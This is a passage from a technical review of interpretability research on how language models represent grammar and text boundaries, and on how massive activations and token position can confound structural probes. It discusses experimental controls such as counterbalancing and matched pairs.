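The clearest link between grammar and a small set of units involves values at the opposite extreme from massive activations. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, studied the intermediate units of the feed-forward block in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B. A unit's pre-activation is the number that enters SiLU, written $a_i^\top x$ in the formula for the feed-forward block. They picked the 1% of units in each layer whose pre-activations differed most from a bell-shaped distribution, and replaced only the negative ones with zero:

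$$z' = \max(z,0).$$

This small change sharply reduced accuracy on BLiMP and on a second set of about 350,000 grammatical pairs. For comparison, Kong and colleagues did the same to the units with the most bell-shaped distributions, adding more until the model's perplexity had risen by the same amount. That took 20% to 50% of the units in each layer, yet accuracy on grammar stayed largely intact. On eight tests of reasoning and knowledge, changing the larger group hurt Llama more, raising error rates by about 11 points, compared with about 4 for the 1%. Changing the 1% therefore hurt grammar more than a general loss of ability would explain. The damage fell mainly on words such as determiners and auxiliaries, and on punctuation.

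SiLU's output never falls below about −0.28, so these signals are tiny. But it turns −1 into −0.27 and −4 into −0.07, so a unit can separate two tokens even when both pre-activations are negative. Kong and colleagues found many such pairs in Pythia-1.4B, which uses the similar function GELU. For example, one unit gave "for" and "the" very different negative values although their input vectors were similar.

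The selected 1% of units may include some that produce massive activations, because a unit with a huge value at one token and ordinary values elsewhere would also have a distribution far from bell-shaped. But massive activations come from large positive pre-activations, and the intervention doesn't change positive values. The loss of grammatical accuracy is therefore unlikely to come from removing massive activations, although Kong and colleagues did not measure them.

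These units are also not dimensions of the hidden state. $W_{\text{down}}$ can spread each unit's signal over thousands of those dimensions. A probe may be able to read the combined result, but it can't be used to identify which unit the signal came from.

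## What do probes find about sentence, paragraph and discourse boundaries?

Massive activations often fall on periods and newlines, but they would make very poor boundary markers because they miss nearly every boundary in a long text. The rest of the hidden state at a delimiter is more informative. It holds information about the text before the delimiter and, at a paragraph break, about the text after it. There is much less evidence on whether models represent boundaries that have no punctuation.

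### How many sentence ends would massive activations find?

In LLaMA2-7B, only the first token and the first period or newline are spike tokens. Suppose a text has 200 sentences, each ending with a period, and a detector marks a boundary at every spike token. It marks two, and only the one at the first period is correct. Its recall, the share of real boundaries it finds, is therefore 1/200, or 0.5%.

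Accuracy would hide this failure. The detector is right about 3,800 of the 4,000 tokens, or 95%, the same as a detector that never reports a boundary. Even its one correct report would be wrong if the first period in the text belonged to an abbreviation such as "Dr."

For a text with $n$ sentence ends, recall is $1/n$, so the result depends on how the researcher divides up the data. With the same model and the same 200 sentences, recall is 0.5% if the sentences form one text, 20% if they are split into five-sentence paragraphs, and 100% if they are processed one at a time, since every period is then the first in its text.

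Massive activations are no better at marking sentence ends in other models. LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2 have them only at the first token, so their recall is zero. Mixtral-8x7B has them at more delimiters, but Sun and colleagues found most of its spike tokens in the early part of 4,096-token inputs, so whether a delimiter has a massive activation depends on how early it comes as well as on its type. If Mixtral marked every sentence end in the first tenth of a text and none after that, its recall would be about 10%, and the massive activations at words such as "and" and "of" would add false positives.

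### Three tasks that a boundary probe may solve

A probe that does well at finding boundaries may be doing any of three things.

| Task | Example | What the probe needs |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising punctuation | Telling a period from a word | The identity of the token |
| Detecting a boundary with no overt mark | Noticing at "because" that a new clause has begun in "She left because it was late" | Some knowledge of how the words group together |
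| Anticipating a boundary | Predicting at the end of a sentence that the paragraph ends there too | Information about text that the model has not yet read |

Punctuation is easy to recognise because a period's embedding identifies it before the first layer. Models also seem to devote many features to punctuation. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes one feature as responding to sentence-final periods, another to sentence-ending full stops, and a third to commas, parentheses, section breaks and short function words at clause boundaries. Telling a sentence-final period from the one in "Dr." takes some context, but all three descriptions mention visible marks.

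### Moving a paragraph break into an empty prompt

A delimiter's hidden state can also contain information about what comes next. Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, asked Gemma 2 9B to write about one topic and then another, with a double newline between the paragraphs. They generated 50 texts for each of 20 topic pairs. They then saved the activations at the double newline from every layer and put them into a fresh copy of the model, whose prompt contained only the start token and a double newline. If the copy wrote about the second topic, the information must have come from that one token.

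They measured the cosine distance between the sentence embeddings of each new text and the original second paragraph (0 means the two embeddings point the same way). For comparison, they generated texts from the same empty prompt without the saved activations, giving the model up to two tokens of the original paragraph as a hint.

| Starting point | Mean distance from the original paragraph |
|---|---|
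| Empty prompt | 0.973 |
| Empty prompt and the first token of the paragraph | 0.616 |
| Empty prompt and the first two tokens | 0.303 |
| Empty prompt with the transplanted activations | 0.214 |

The hints matter because the last layer's activations largely determine the next token. Without them, the transplant could seem to work well just by passing on the paragraph's first word. The transplant still did slightly better than two tokens of hints.

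The information may also be fairly shallow. The instructions named both topics, so the information about the second topic at the double newline could simply have come from the prompt. With more complex topics, Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues found that only part of the topic was preserved. In one example, a paragraph about storing alternative energy became one about alternative energy sources. They describe these cases as anecdotal.

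Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, repeated the transplant with Llama 3.2 3B on a much larger and more varied set of generated texts. They also trained a linear probe to predict an embedding of the next paragraph, which a separate decoder turned into text. The average similarity to the real paragraph was 0.43 for the transplant and 0.55 for the probe. For comparison, an empty prompt scored 0.20, an empty prompt with five tokens revealed scored 0.50, and the model scored 0.82 when it could reread the whole context. A small neural network did no better than the linear probe, scoring 0.50 against 0.51 on a different similarity measure.

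These scores probably overstate how much the model has planned. Neighbouring paragraphs in ordinary text share a topic, so a hidden state that only summarised the previous paragraph would also help predict the next one. The 2024 experiment avoids this problem by switching topics abruptly.

*ParaScopes* also tests where information about the next paragraph appears when the topic switches between paragraphs. With 20 pairs of topics in Gemma 2 9B, transplants from tokens just before the double newline produced text with an average similarity of 0.12 to the second paragraph, compared with 0.48 at the double newline and 0.65 just after it. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues conclude that the model mostly forms its plan for a paragraph when it reaches the break.

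The low score before the break may not mean that the hidden state lacks the next topic. A model that receives the hidden state of a word in mid-sentence will normally continue that sentence, even if the state also contains the next topic. A trained probe would be a better test of whether the topic is there. The paper also reports that a double newline triggers this kind of planning only in certain cases.

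### Separators as summaries of the text before them

To produce each new token, a transformer uses the keys and values saved for earlier tokens. In *SepLLM*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested how many of these Llama 3 8B needs by keeping only those of the first three tokens, the 256 most recent tokens and all separators (punctuation marks, tabs and newlines). They used two benchmarks, MMLU and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

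| Tokens kept | Share of saved keys and values kept (GSM8K) | GSM8K accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 77.8% | 65.7% |
| First 3, nearest 256 and all separators | 47% | 77.2% | 64.7% |
| First 3, nearest 256 and every fourth token in between | 49% | 72.7% | 62.9% |
| First 3 and nearest 380 | 48% | 70.9% | 63.4% |

The version in the third row is a useful control for position because it keeps about as many tokens as the separator version, spread over the same text, regardless of where segments end. Keeping separators scored 4.5 points higher on GSM8K and 1.8 points higher on MMLU. The gain can't come from the first token's massive activations, since all four versions keep that token.

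The choice of separators matters too. Reducing the set from nine kinds to four lowered the GSM8K score only to 76.7%. Reducing it to two lowered the score to 70.7%, although the share of saved keys and values hardly changed.

The evidence less clearly supports Chen, Shi and colleagues' claim that a separator summarises its whole segment. The GSM8K prompt puts eight worked examples before the problem to be solved. The nearest 256 tokens probably cover most of that problem, so the separators may only have to preserve the general pattern of the examples. In a second test, the model usually found a single fact hidden in a long text. But the versions tested kept full attention in the first and last layers, so the model could still read the fact directly.

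Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured more directly how much earlier text one token's hidden states contain. They combined the token's hidden states from all layers into one vector $e_i$ and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding text from it. The score for token $i$ is the reconstruction loss,

$$C_i=-\log P(w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}\mid e_i),$$

where $w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}$ are the earlier tokens. A low score means that the text is easy to recover. In models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, punctuation and determiners such as "the" had the lowest average scores, while nouns had some of the highest.

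The score increases with position because the formula adds up the loss over all earlier tokens. At an average loss of 2 per token, it is 20 at position 11 and 200 at position 101. Determiners often come early in a sentence, which may lower their scores in short fragments. Periods come at the end, so position is less likely to explain their low scores. The result for determiners also suggests that another control for *SepLLM* would be to keep the keys and values of words like "the" instead of those of the separators.

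Razzhigaev and colleagues also deleted all punctuation from the input of four models. Accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.4 points on MMLU and by 2.9 to 5.1 points on BABILong, a test of reasoning over long texts. These drops are weaker evidence that punctuation stores context, because text without punctuation is also harder to parse and unlike most of the training data. In another experiment, GPT-4o removed only the punctuation and function words that it classified as unnecessary. For two of the four models, this lowered BABILong accuracy more than deleting all punctuation and common function words did, so removing more tokens doesn't always do more damage.

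Reliance on punctuation varies greatly between models. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models to answer questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They then zeroed the hidden states of either all periods and question marks or all other tokens at one layer. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for good accuracy in 5 of 12 layers in GPT-2, 1 of 24 in a DeepSeek model, and none in a Gemma model.

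The GPT-2 result depends mostly on the question mark, which was enough by itself in the last five layers. In the example, the question mark is also the last token of the prompt, where GPT-2 normally forms its answer, so any other final token might work just as well.

Swapping single periods between texts gives better evidence. Chauhan and colleagues took the first period in one text, which followed "Dave is nice", and replaced its hidden state with that of the period after "Ben is purple" in another text. They asked "Is Ben purple?" In the DeepSeek model, the share of answers that matched the second text rose from about 20% to about 60% at layer 4 and then fell. The share also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but it hardly changed in Gemma. So in DeepSeek and GPT-2, a period briefly holds usable information about the sentence before it. Massive activations can't explain this in GPT-2, because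 the period has none there.

### Discourse units and relations

Discourse is the structure that connects clauses and sentences into a text. Rhetorical Structure Theory, a framework from the 1980s, divides a text into elementary discourse units, which are usually clauses or sentences. A discourse relation is the connection between two units, such as cause and effect or contrast. One unit, the nucleus, may carry the main point while the other, the satellite, supports it. In "John passed because he studied hard", the second clause is a satellite that gives the cause.

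*Discourse Probing of Pretrained Language Models* (Koto, Lau and Baldwin, 2021) built an early set of seven discourse tests and applied them to seven models, including BERT, RoBERTa, BART and GPT-2. The probes had to choose the next sentence, restore the order of shuffled sentences, choose a connective such as "although", identify the nucleus of a discourse relation, name the relation, divide a text into discourse units and pick the right ending for a story. Most models chose the next sentence correctly at least 80% of the time, but their orderings of shuffled sentences correlated only about 0.4 with the true order. RoBERTa and BART's encoder, the half that reads the input, did best overall, while GPT-2 was weaker.

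The segmentation test is the most direct test of boundaries. The probe labels every word piece as a boundary or not. Some units end without punctuation, such as "John passed" in "John passed because he studied hard", and a single score for all boundaries doesn't separate these from the ones marked by a comma or period. The test also favours models that read in both directions. If the label is on the last word of a unit, RoBERTa has access to the "because" that follows, but GPT-2 has to predict it.

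GPT-2's massive activations may explain its weakness on some of the other tests. For most models, Koto and colleagues averaged the hidden states over each sentence before training the probe. The first sentence's average would then include GPT-2's massive activations, which could make the probe harder to train.

More recent work has found discourse information in much larger decoder models, which process text from left to right. Eichin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set*, tested 23 of them on 13 languages. They grouped the labels of several discourse frameworks into 17 classes and trained a small neural network to classify the relation between two given units of text. The best probe reached about 58% accuracy, compared with 47.9% for an earlier system fine-tuned for the task. Accuracy rose quickly over the early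 layers of the best model, Aya-23-35B, and levelled off around layers 10 to 15.

The input to these probes is attention weights, not hidden states. It consists of each head's largest weight within the first unit, within the second and between the two, which makes 3,072 numbers for a model with 32 layers of 32 heads. These maxima also depend on how long the units are and how far apart their words are. They can reveal the start of a document too, because the first token's attention weight on itself is always 1, so the maximum within the first unit is 1 in every head if that unit contains the token. This affects only one unit per document, but length affects every unit. A baseline that uses only the units' lengths and positions would show how much of the 58% those factors explain.

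The probes are also given the two units, so they don't have to find any boundary. Many relations also have an explicit connective such as "because", which makes them easier to classify. Eichin and colleagues suggest this as one reason a probe trained only on Thai did well, since the Thai data contain only relations with connectives.

*For What Reason?* (Bhattacharyya and Wein, 2026) controlled for both length and cue words. It used pairs of sentences with the same number of words, such as "She breaks rules, so she was unable to join the team" and "She breaks rules, yet she was able to join the team". Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B had to fill in "able" or "unable". When the first clause is positive, as in "John studied hard", "so" goes with "able" and "yet" with "unable". The connective alone therefore doesn't reveal the answer. Without worked examples in the prompt, Llama had an F1 score of 0.96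 and Mistral 0.80.

They then copied activations from one sentence of a pair into the other. Copying the attention output at "so" or "yet" changed the answer in early to middle layers. At the last token, copying the hidden state had little effect in Llama until about layer 15, where the answer flipped. This suggests that the model first represents the relation at the connective and later uses it when it has to answer. Position and length can't easily explain the result. However, the sentences all contain a comma and a connective, so the model never has to find an unmarked boundary.

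### Boundaries without a mark

A fair test needs boundaries and non-boundaries that follow text that looks the same. Paragraph breaks in speech transcripts are a good case, because every sentence ends in similar punctuation but only some sentences end a paragraph. *Paragraph Segmentation Revisited* (2025) describes a method that inserts a paragraph break at each sentence end where a break is more probable than continuing.

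The method uses the model's output, but its result also says something about the hidden state. If $u_b$ and $u_c$ are the output weights for a break token and a token that continues the paragraph, and $h$ is the last hidden state after normalisation, then

$$\log\frac{p_b}{p_c}=(u_b-u_c)^\top h.$$

The comparison is therefore a linear probe whose weights come from the model itself. If it predicts breaks better than chance, a linear probe trained on the last layer could use the same information. The trained probe's success would show that the model anticipates breaks, but not how. Breaks may become more likely as a paragraph gets longer, so a count of the sentences so far could be enough to predict them, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks characters to decide when to end a line.

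Tokenisation can turn this task back into recognising punctuation. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues note that Llama 3 models combine a period and a double newline into one token, while Gemma 2 uses separate tokens. In Llama 3, a probe at the combined token can detect the end of a paragraph from the token alone, so a test of anticipation has to probe the token before it.

There is therefore strong evidence that models recognise punctuation, and fairly good evidence that they encode information about the coming paragraph once they reach a break. The early segmentation test includes unmarked boundaries but doesn't separate them from marked ones. The later discourse studies supply the segments or the connective, so they test how a model relates two segments, not whether it can find where one ends.

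### Did anyone test the extreme dimensions alone?

None of these experiments tested massive activations or outlier dimensions separately. The transplants moved all dimensions together, *SepLLM* kept or discarded whole keys and values, and Chauhan and colleagues zeroed or swapped whole hidden states. The discourse probes read sentence averages or attention weights.

Massive activations are still unlikely to explain the results about content. Their values are nearly the same in every text, so they can't make one transplant produce a paragraph about monster trucks and another a paragraph about kidney disease, two of the topics in *ParaScopes*. Outlier dimensions are harder to rule out, because their values vary more between tokens, and Roh and colleagues linked some of them to topic in a smaller Gemma 2 model.

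Two easy variants of the double-newline experiment would test whether the extreme dimensions carry information about the coming paragraph. One would transplant only those dimensions, and the other would transplant everything else and leave the empty prompt's own extreme values in place. If the extreme dimensions carry no such information, the first variant should give a distance close to the empty prompt's 0.973, and the second should give one close to the full transplant's 0.214. Leaving the extreme values in place also avoids the side effects of zeroing them.

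## How can token position make a structural probe succeed?

A probe can predict a structural label from position alone if the hidden states encode each token's position and position predicts the label. Both conditions are common. In English, subjects usually come before objects, and a title normally opens its document. A high score may then show only that the probe can decode each token's position.

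### How position enters a hidden state

GPT-2 and BERT add position vectors to the token embeddings, so the input to the first layer already contains position information. Most later models use rotary encoding instead, and *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) lists PaLM, Gemma and the LLaMA models among them. Rotary encoding reflects only the distance between two tokens, so by itself it doesn't let a model distinguish a word at position 50 from the same word at position 100.

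These models can still tell positions apart. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, trace this to two sources. One is the causal mask, which stops a token from attending to later ones. If the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ depends only on their distance, the attention weight is

$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{f(i-j)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{i}e^{f(i-k)}}.$$

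The numerator depends only on distance, but the denominator is a sum of $i$ terms, so it depends on the token's position. If all scores are equal, each weight is $1/i$. The first token then gets 10% of the attention from the token at position 10 and 1% from the token at position 100.

The other source is the first token, whose hidden state depends only on which token it is. If every text begins with the same start token, this state is the same in every text. Ruscio and colleagues found no variation across eight prompts in Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral-7B, and the vector was about 14 times as long as a typical token's. How much of this constant vector a later token takes in can therefore reveal that token's position.

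To measure the effect, they predicted each head's attention scores from distance alone, and then from distance and absolute position. Adding absolute position raised the share of variance explained by only 0.014 to 0.018 on average in three models. But the gain was 0.25 to 0.31 for the first five tokens, about 0.03 for tokens 13 to 25, and below 0.01 after token 100. Many probing datasets consist of single sentences, so most of their tokens fall in the range where position has the strongest effect.

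It's less clear how much each source contributes. When Ruscio and colleagues removed the causal mask from Mistral-7B, 12% of the effect remained in the model as a whole, but about half or more remained at every layer. These figures conflict, because the share for the whole model must lie between the lowest and highest shares for single layers. The first token clearly contributes. In Llama 3.2 3B with the mask removed, replacing the start token's embedding with another token's reduced the effect at the first five tokens by 40%.

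Small differences can also grow with depth. *Short Data, Long Context* (2026) compares copies of the same text at different positions and reports that their hidden states become less alike from layer to layer.

Models that read in both directions have no causal mask, and rotary encoding seems to leave less positional information in their hidden states. In *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026) trained small BERT-like models with different position encodings. The hidden states of the rotary version held only weak information about the large-scale layout of a text.

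### Separating position from context

Averaging over many texts can isolate the part of a hidden state that depends on position. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split the hidden state at position $t$ of text $c$ into four parts:

$$h_{c,t}=\mu+\mathrm{pos}_t+\mathrm{ctx}_c+\mathrm{resid}_{c,t}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean over all texts and positions. The position part $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the mean at position $t$ over all texts, minus $\mu$. The context part $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the mean of text $c$ over all its positions, minus $\mu$. The remainder includes most of what is specific to the word.

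Suppose one dimension has the values 1 and 3 at the two positions of text A, and 5 and 11 at the same positions of text B. The overall mean is 5. The position means are 3 and 7, so the position parts are −2 and +2. The text means are 2 and 8, so the context parts are −3 and +3. The value 11 is therefore the overall mean of 5, plus a position part of 2, a context part of 3 and a remainder of 1.

Song and Zhong applied this to GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM and Llama 2. The position part took up only about 8 to 13 directions of the hidden state and formed a smooth curve, often a spiral. In GPT-2, almost all of the pattern consisted of slow changes along the text. These make early and late tokens especially easy to tell apart, and many structural labels follow that contrast. BLOOM produced a similar curve even from random tokens, so the curve doesn't depend on grammar.

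They also report that the position and context parts are nearly perpendicular. This is clear in GPT-2 and BERT, where the average cosine similarity was about 0.05 or less. In Llama 2 it was 0.19 to 0.32, above their random baseline of about 0.1.

The size of the position part varies more than its shape. The table gives the position part's largest singular value relative to that of the centred hidden states, averaged over layers.

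| Model | Position encoding | Relative size of the position part |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Learned embeddings | 0.76–0.84 |
| BERT | Learned embeddings | 0.76–0.78 |
| BLOOM | Adjustment to attention scores based on distance | 0.30–0.31 |
| Llama 2 7B | Rotary | 0.07–0.21 |

The measure compares only the strongest hidden-state direction with the strongest position direction, so a value of 0.84 doesn't mean that 84% of the hidden state encodes position. The averages also combine layers with very different values. On web text, GPT-2's value was above 0.97 up to layer 8 but only 0.08 at the last layer, so a probe on the last layer has much less position information to use.

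The Llama 2 figures may mostly reflect massive activations rather than ordinary tokens. Song and Zhong left out the first token, but LLaMA2-7B also has massive activations at the first period or newline. After the embedding layer, nearly all of the position part lay in one direction, and its size barely changed until late in the model. We would expect both results if these massive activations dominated the position part.

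The size also fits this explanation. If the first period or newline is at position $t$ in a share $f_t$ of the texts, the relative size should be about $\sqrt{\sum_t f_t^2}$. If each token has a 1 in 24 chance of being a period or newline, this gives 0.146, the value measured on web text at several layers. For code, the measured 0.22 would require a chance of about 1 in 11. Both rates are realistic. The measure would then reflect how widely the position of the first period or newline varies, rather than how much position information the other tokens hold.

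In *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) averaged hidden states in the same way for Llama 3 8B, Yi-9B and Qwen1.5-7B. After the first layer, only the first few positions had clearly distinct averages. In small models based on TinyLlama, every position had a distinct average by layer 7, even in a version with no positional encoding. This confirms that hidden states come to encode position in models without learned position vectors.

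Dong and colleagues conclude that the first tokens act as anchors from which later tokens get their positions. When they removed the position-specific part of the first tokens' value vectors in Llama 3 8B, the new position averages for later tokens had a cosine similarity of only 0.21 with the originals. But perplexity also rose from 6.7 to over 1,000, so the model no longer worked, probably because its attention sinks now returned the wrong constant.

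Deleting the first tokens' value vectors altogether did less damage, with perplexity rising only to 16 and a similarity of 0.75. The similarity was 0.98 in Yi-9B and Qwen1.5-7B, so later tokens in those models seem to get most of their position information in some other way.

### Why position predicts structure

Document layout can tie a label to a single position. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to test whether LLaMA2-13B represents titles, by having it separate the first token of each document's title from the first tokens of later paragraphs. If the input has no start token, nearly every title token in the data is a spike token and no paragraph token is. A threshold on one massive dimension would then score almost 100%, and it would score just as well if the documents opened with dates instead of titles.

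The link between grammatical role and token position is usually looser. Suppose a test set has 500 subjects and 500 objects, and that 450 of the subjects and 50 of the objects come early in their sentences.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 450 | 50 |
| Objects | 50 | 450 |

A rule that labels every early noun a subject and every late noun an object is right for 900 of 1,000 test nouns, or 90%. A probe that scores 91% on the hidden states gets only ten more right. The standard error of its score is about 0.9 percentage points, so the gain could be due to chance. The score therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the model represents subjects and objects.

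The score also doesn't prove that the probe relies on position. Two very different probes could both score 91%.

| Probe | Correct among the 900 nouns in the usual place | Correct among the 100 nouns in the unusual place | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads position and little else | 900 | 10 | 910 |
| Reads grammatical role and ignores position | 819 | 91 | 910 |

With equal numbers of subjects and objects, guessing scores 50%, but the position rule still scores 90%. Papadimitriou and colleagues balanced their labels this way and ran single sentences through the models, so a noun's position in the input was also its position in the sentence.

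Position is still unlikely to be the main explanation for their results. Their layer-0 probe used word vectors without position vectors, so its high accuracy on typical nouns can't come from position. Position is easiest to read in BERT's lowest layers, so a probe that relied on it would also label "onion" in "The onion chopped the chef" correctly there. But the probes got such nouns right only in higher layers.

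### Position in BERT's main clusters

Position can be one of the largest differences between hidden states, even in studies that aren't looking for it. Schuster and Hegelich (2022), in *From BERT's Point of View*, replaced one word in each text with BERT's mask symbol, so that every token they studied started from the same embedding. They grouped the hidden states of these tokens into two or five clusters and found the first two principal components. They then reversed the usual probing procedure by training small networks to predict a token's cluster or component values from simple descriptions of its context.

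One network received the surrounding words without their order, another received the parts of speech in order, and a third received only the number of tokens before and after the masked word. The comparison covered four datasets and two models, BERT and DeBERTa, a later model that handles position differently.

The ordered parts of speech gave the best predictions in almost every case. On average, they beat position alone by 0.26 in F1 score for the clusters and by 0.40 in $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) for the components. The list of parts of speech also reveals the token's position, so these gaps measure what the parts of speech add beyond position. The gaps are large, so position explains only part of the pattern, but in many settings position alone scored at least half as high as the parts of speech.

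Some clusters followed grammar closely. In a dataset of words for people, parts of speech explained 88% of the variance in BERT's components in one setting, and one cluster contained only tokens followed by an apostrophe. In tweets, by contrast, BERT's last layer separated tokens at the end of a sentence from the rest, whether or not punctuation followed.

These results concern only the largest differences between hidden states, and a probe trained on labels can use smaller ones. But regularisation favours dimensions with large variation, so a probe is likely to use position if position helps predict the label at all. The third network also had access to the sentence's length, which may explain part of its success.

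### The pronoun features that followed the first token

The first token can also make a feature seem grammatical. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3 8B with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set, in this case 131,072. They trained classifiers to predict parts of speech from the features and kept the 498 most useful ones. A classifier that used only these was about 88% accurate.

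They then tested the features on simple sentences such as "I see the dog". Several pronoun features were active at "I", as expected. But "I" was also the first word, so they put "1." in front of the sentences, as in "1. I saw the cute cat". The features that had been active at "I" now appeared at "1". If they had detected pronouns, they would have stayed with "I". (The paper's text reports that all of these features moved, but the caption of its one printed example mentions only "several".)

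The data used to select the features may be the cause. Bondielli and colleagues ran the sentences of a large annotated corpus through the model. Pronouns often open sentences, so a feature that detects the first token would help predict pronouns. A spike token's hidden state is nearly constant whatever the word, so it would produce such a feature.

This doesn't undermine the study's main result. Only about 6% of the corpus's tokens come first in a sentence (14,353 of 252,284), so features for the first token can't account for an overall accuracy of 88%. The problem is much worse in the simple test sentences, which all begin with "I" or "There", because a feature for the first token looks exactly like a feature for the opening word's part of speech.

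### When position is real content

Sometimes a model's task depends on position. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, uses a character count to predict line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues tested the model on prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model assigned high probability to line breaks in the right places. A linear probe on the hidden states after layer 1 recovered the number of characters since the last line break with an $R^2$ of 0.985.

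Because the number of characters since the last line break resets on every line and depends on token lengths, the model can't get it directly from its encoding of each token's position in the text. But it would be closely related to the number of tokens since the last line break, so the probe's score alone is not conclusive.

Interventions gave stronger evidence that the model uses the count. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions that represent the count, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. In a line with 42 characters so far, they also replaced the part of the hidden state that represents 42 with the average for other counts. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they changed only six directions.

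*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* found that, in a small model trained to break lines, the curve that represents the count appeared during training when the model began to predict line breaks accurately. Removing the count's directions early in training had no effect.

Whether position is a confound therefore depends on what the researcher claims. A probe for progress along a line should use position, but a probe for subjects should still work when subjects and objects are equally common at every position.

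A model can also turn position into information about structure. Lequeu and colleagues trained a BERT-like model with 48 dimensions for position and 720 for meaning, and shifted the position numbers at random so that words did not become tied to particular positions. In deeper layers, the position dimensions increasingly grouped tokens from the same sentence. Attention patterns based on these dimensions also separated sentences and paragraphs.

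This evidence comes mostly from plots of one small model designed to keep the two kinds of information apart. But it suggests that removing everything related to position from a hidden state could also remove real information about sentence boundaries.

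## Which controls separate structure from position?

The most reliable control is a dataset in which position doesn't predict the label, because a probe can't use position to predict the label there. When researchers can't build one, they can estimate how much information about the label the hidden state adds beyond position, but this estimate depends on more assumptions. Every control leaves some other explanation open, so a convincing study needs several controls.

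### Counterbalancing

Counterbalancing means building the data so that every label occurs equally often at every position. *EMA Is Not All You Need* (Singh, 2026) did this for the first word of sentences from an artificial grammar. In "the big cat chases the small dog", the first "the" belongs to the agent, which does the chasing. In "the dog is chased by the cat", it belongs to the patient, which is chased. The two roles are equally common at the first position, so that position doesn't reveal the role, but later positions need the same check.

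In the example with 450 early subjects and 50 early objects, a rule that uses only position scored 90%. On a counterbalanced test with 250 nouns in each of the four combinations, the same rule labels only the early subjects and late objects correctly, so its accuracy falls to 50%. The test also separates the two hypothetical probes that both scored 91%. The one that reads grammatical role still scores 91%, while the one that reads little except position drops to 55%, because it correctly labels all the nouns in the usual place but only 10% of the others.

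Researchers can get the same figures from the original test set by computing accuracy for each combination and averaging the four accuracies. But only 100 of the 1,000 nouns are in the unusual place, so accuracy on those nouns has a standard error of about 3 points.

A balanced test set shows what an existing probe relies on, but not whether the hidden states encode grammatical role. A probe trained on unbalanced data may have learned position only because it was easier to read. To find out whether the hidden states encode role, researchers have to balance the training set too.

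Balancing existing data by discarding examples can also inflate the score. In the example, balancing this way would mean keeping 50 nouns from each combination, or 200 of the 1,000. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, found this effect when predicting the gender of 217 people from brain scans, with brain size as the confound. They removed up to 46% of the sample to make brain size and gender almost uncorrelated, yet performance often went up. In a simulation they picked to show the effect clearly, the classifier was wrong about 75% of the discarded examples and only 20% of the remaining ones, so the procedure had removed hard cases disproportionately. Choosing which examples to keep at random within each combination of label and position makes this less likely, and writing new sentences avoids it.

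Balanced data can also mislead in cross-validation, where researchers repeatedly hold out part of the data and train on the rest. In *The same analysis approach*, Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017) warn that using the two together can push accuracy above or below its true level. Suppose 50 subjects and 50 objects occur at one position, and a researcher holds out a single subject. The remaining nouns include 49 subjects and 50 objects, so a rule that predicts the more common label at that position wrongly predicts "object". The same error occurs for every noun held out, so the rule scores 0% instead of 50%. Holding out complete balanced sets prevents this.

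Singh's network processes each sentence in both directions, so it can connect the opening "the" with a passive verb further on. A Llama model reads only from left to right, so its hidden state at the opening "the" is identical in both sentences. A probe there can't distinguish agents from patients, even if the model represents the difference at later tokens. The probe has to read a token after the verb, or the sentences need an earlier cue.

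### Matched pairs

A matched pair puts the same word at the same position in two different structures. In "Feed the dog before lunch" and "Then the dog barked loudly", "dog" is the third word, first as an object and then as a subject. In "Yesterday the cat chased the dog" and "Because it was late the dog barked", it is the sixth word, again once in each role. The four sentences together are counterbalanced, and the words before "dog" already determine its role, so the design works for left-to-right models. (What has to match is the number of tokens, which may differ from the number of words.)

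Matched pairs rule out both position and the word itself as explanations, but a probe could still succeed by detecting a nearby cue, such as a verb two words earlier. Using many sentence patterns, and testing the probe on patterns absent from its training data, makes such shortcuts less useful.

Researchers can also match examples by length after collecting them. In *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, Li, Wu and Cui (2026) trained linear probes on sentence embeddings, which are single vectors for whole sentences, to predict how many separate propositions human annotators had found in each sentence. Long sentences contain more propositions, and token count alone had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the human count, higher than the correlations for two of the three probes. Li and colleagues then compared 2,341 pairs of sentences with equal token counts but different numbers of propositions. The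 probes gave the higher score to the sentence with more propositions in 67% to 71% of pairs, against 50% for guessing. The embeddings therefore contain some information beyond length, which the raw correlations could not have shown.

Random assignment is a similar control when the content is arbitrary. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) describes prompts that list 20 objects and the box each is in, with the objects shuffled between prompts. At the token that names the box, one probe predicts its place in the list and another predicts the object. Position can't help predict the object, so the two probes measure order and content separately.

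### Moving the text and dropping spike tokens

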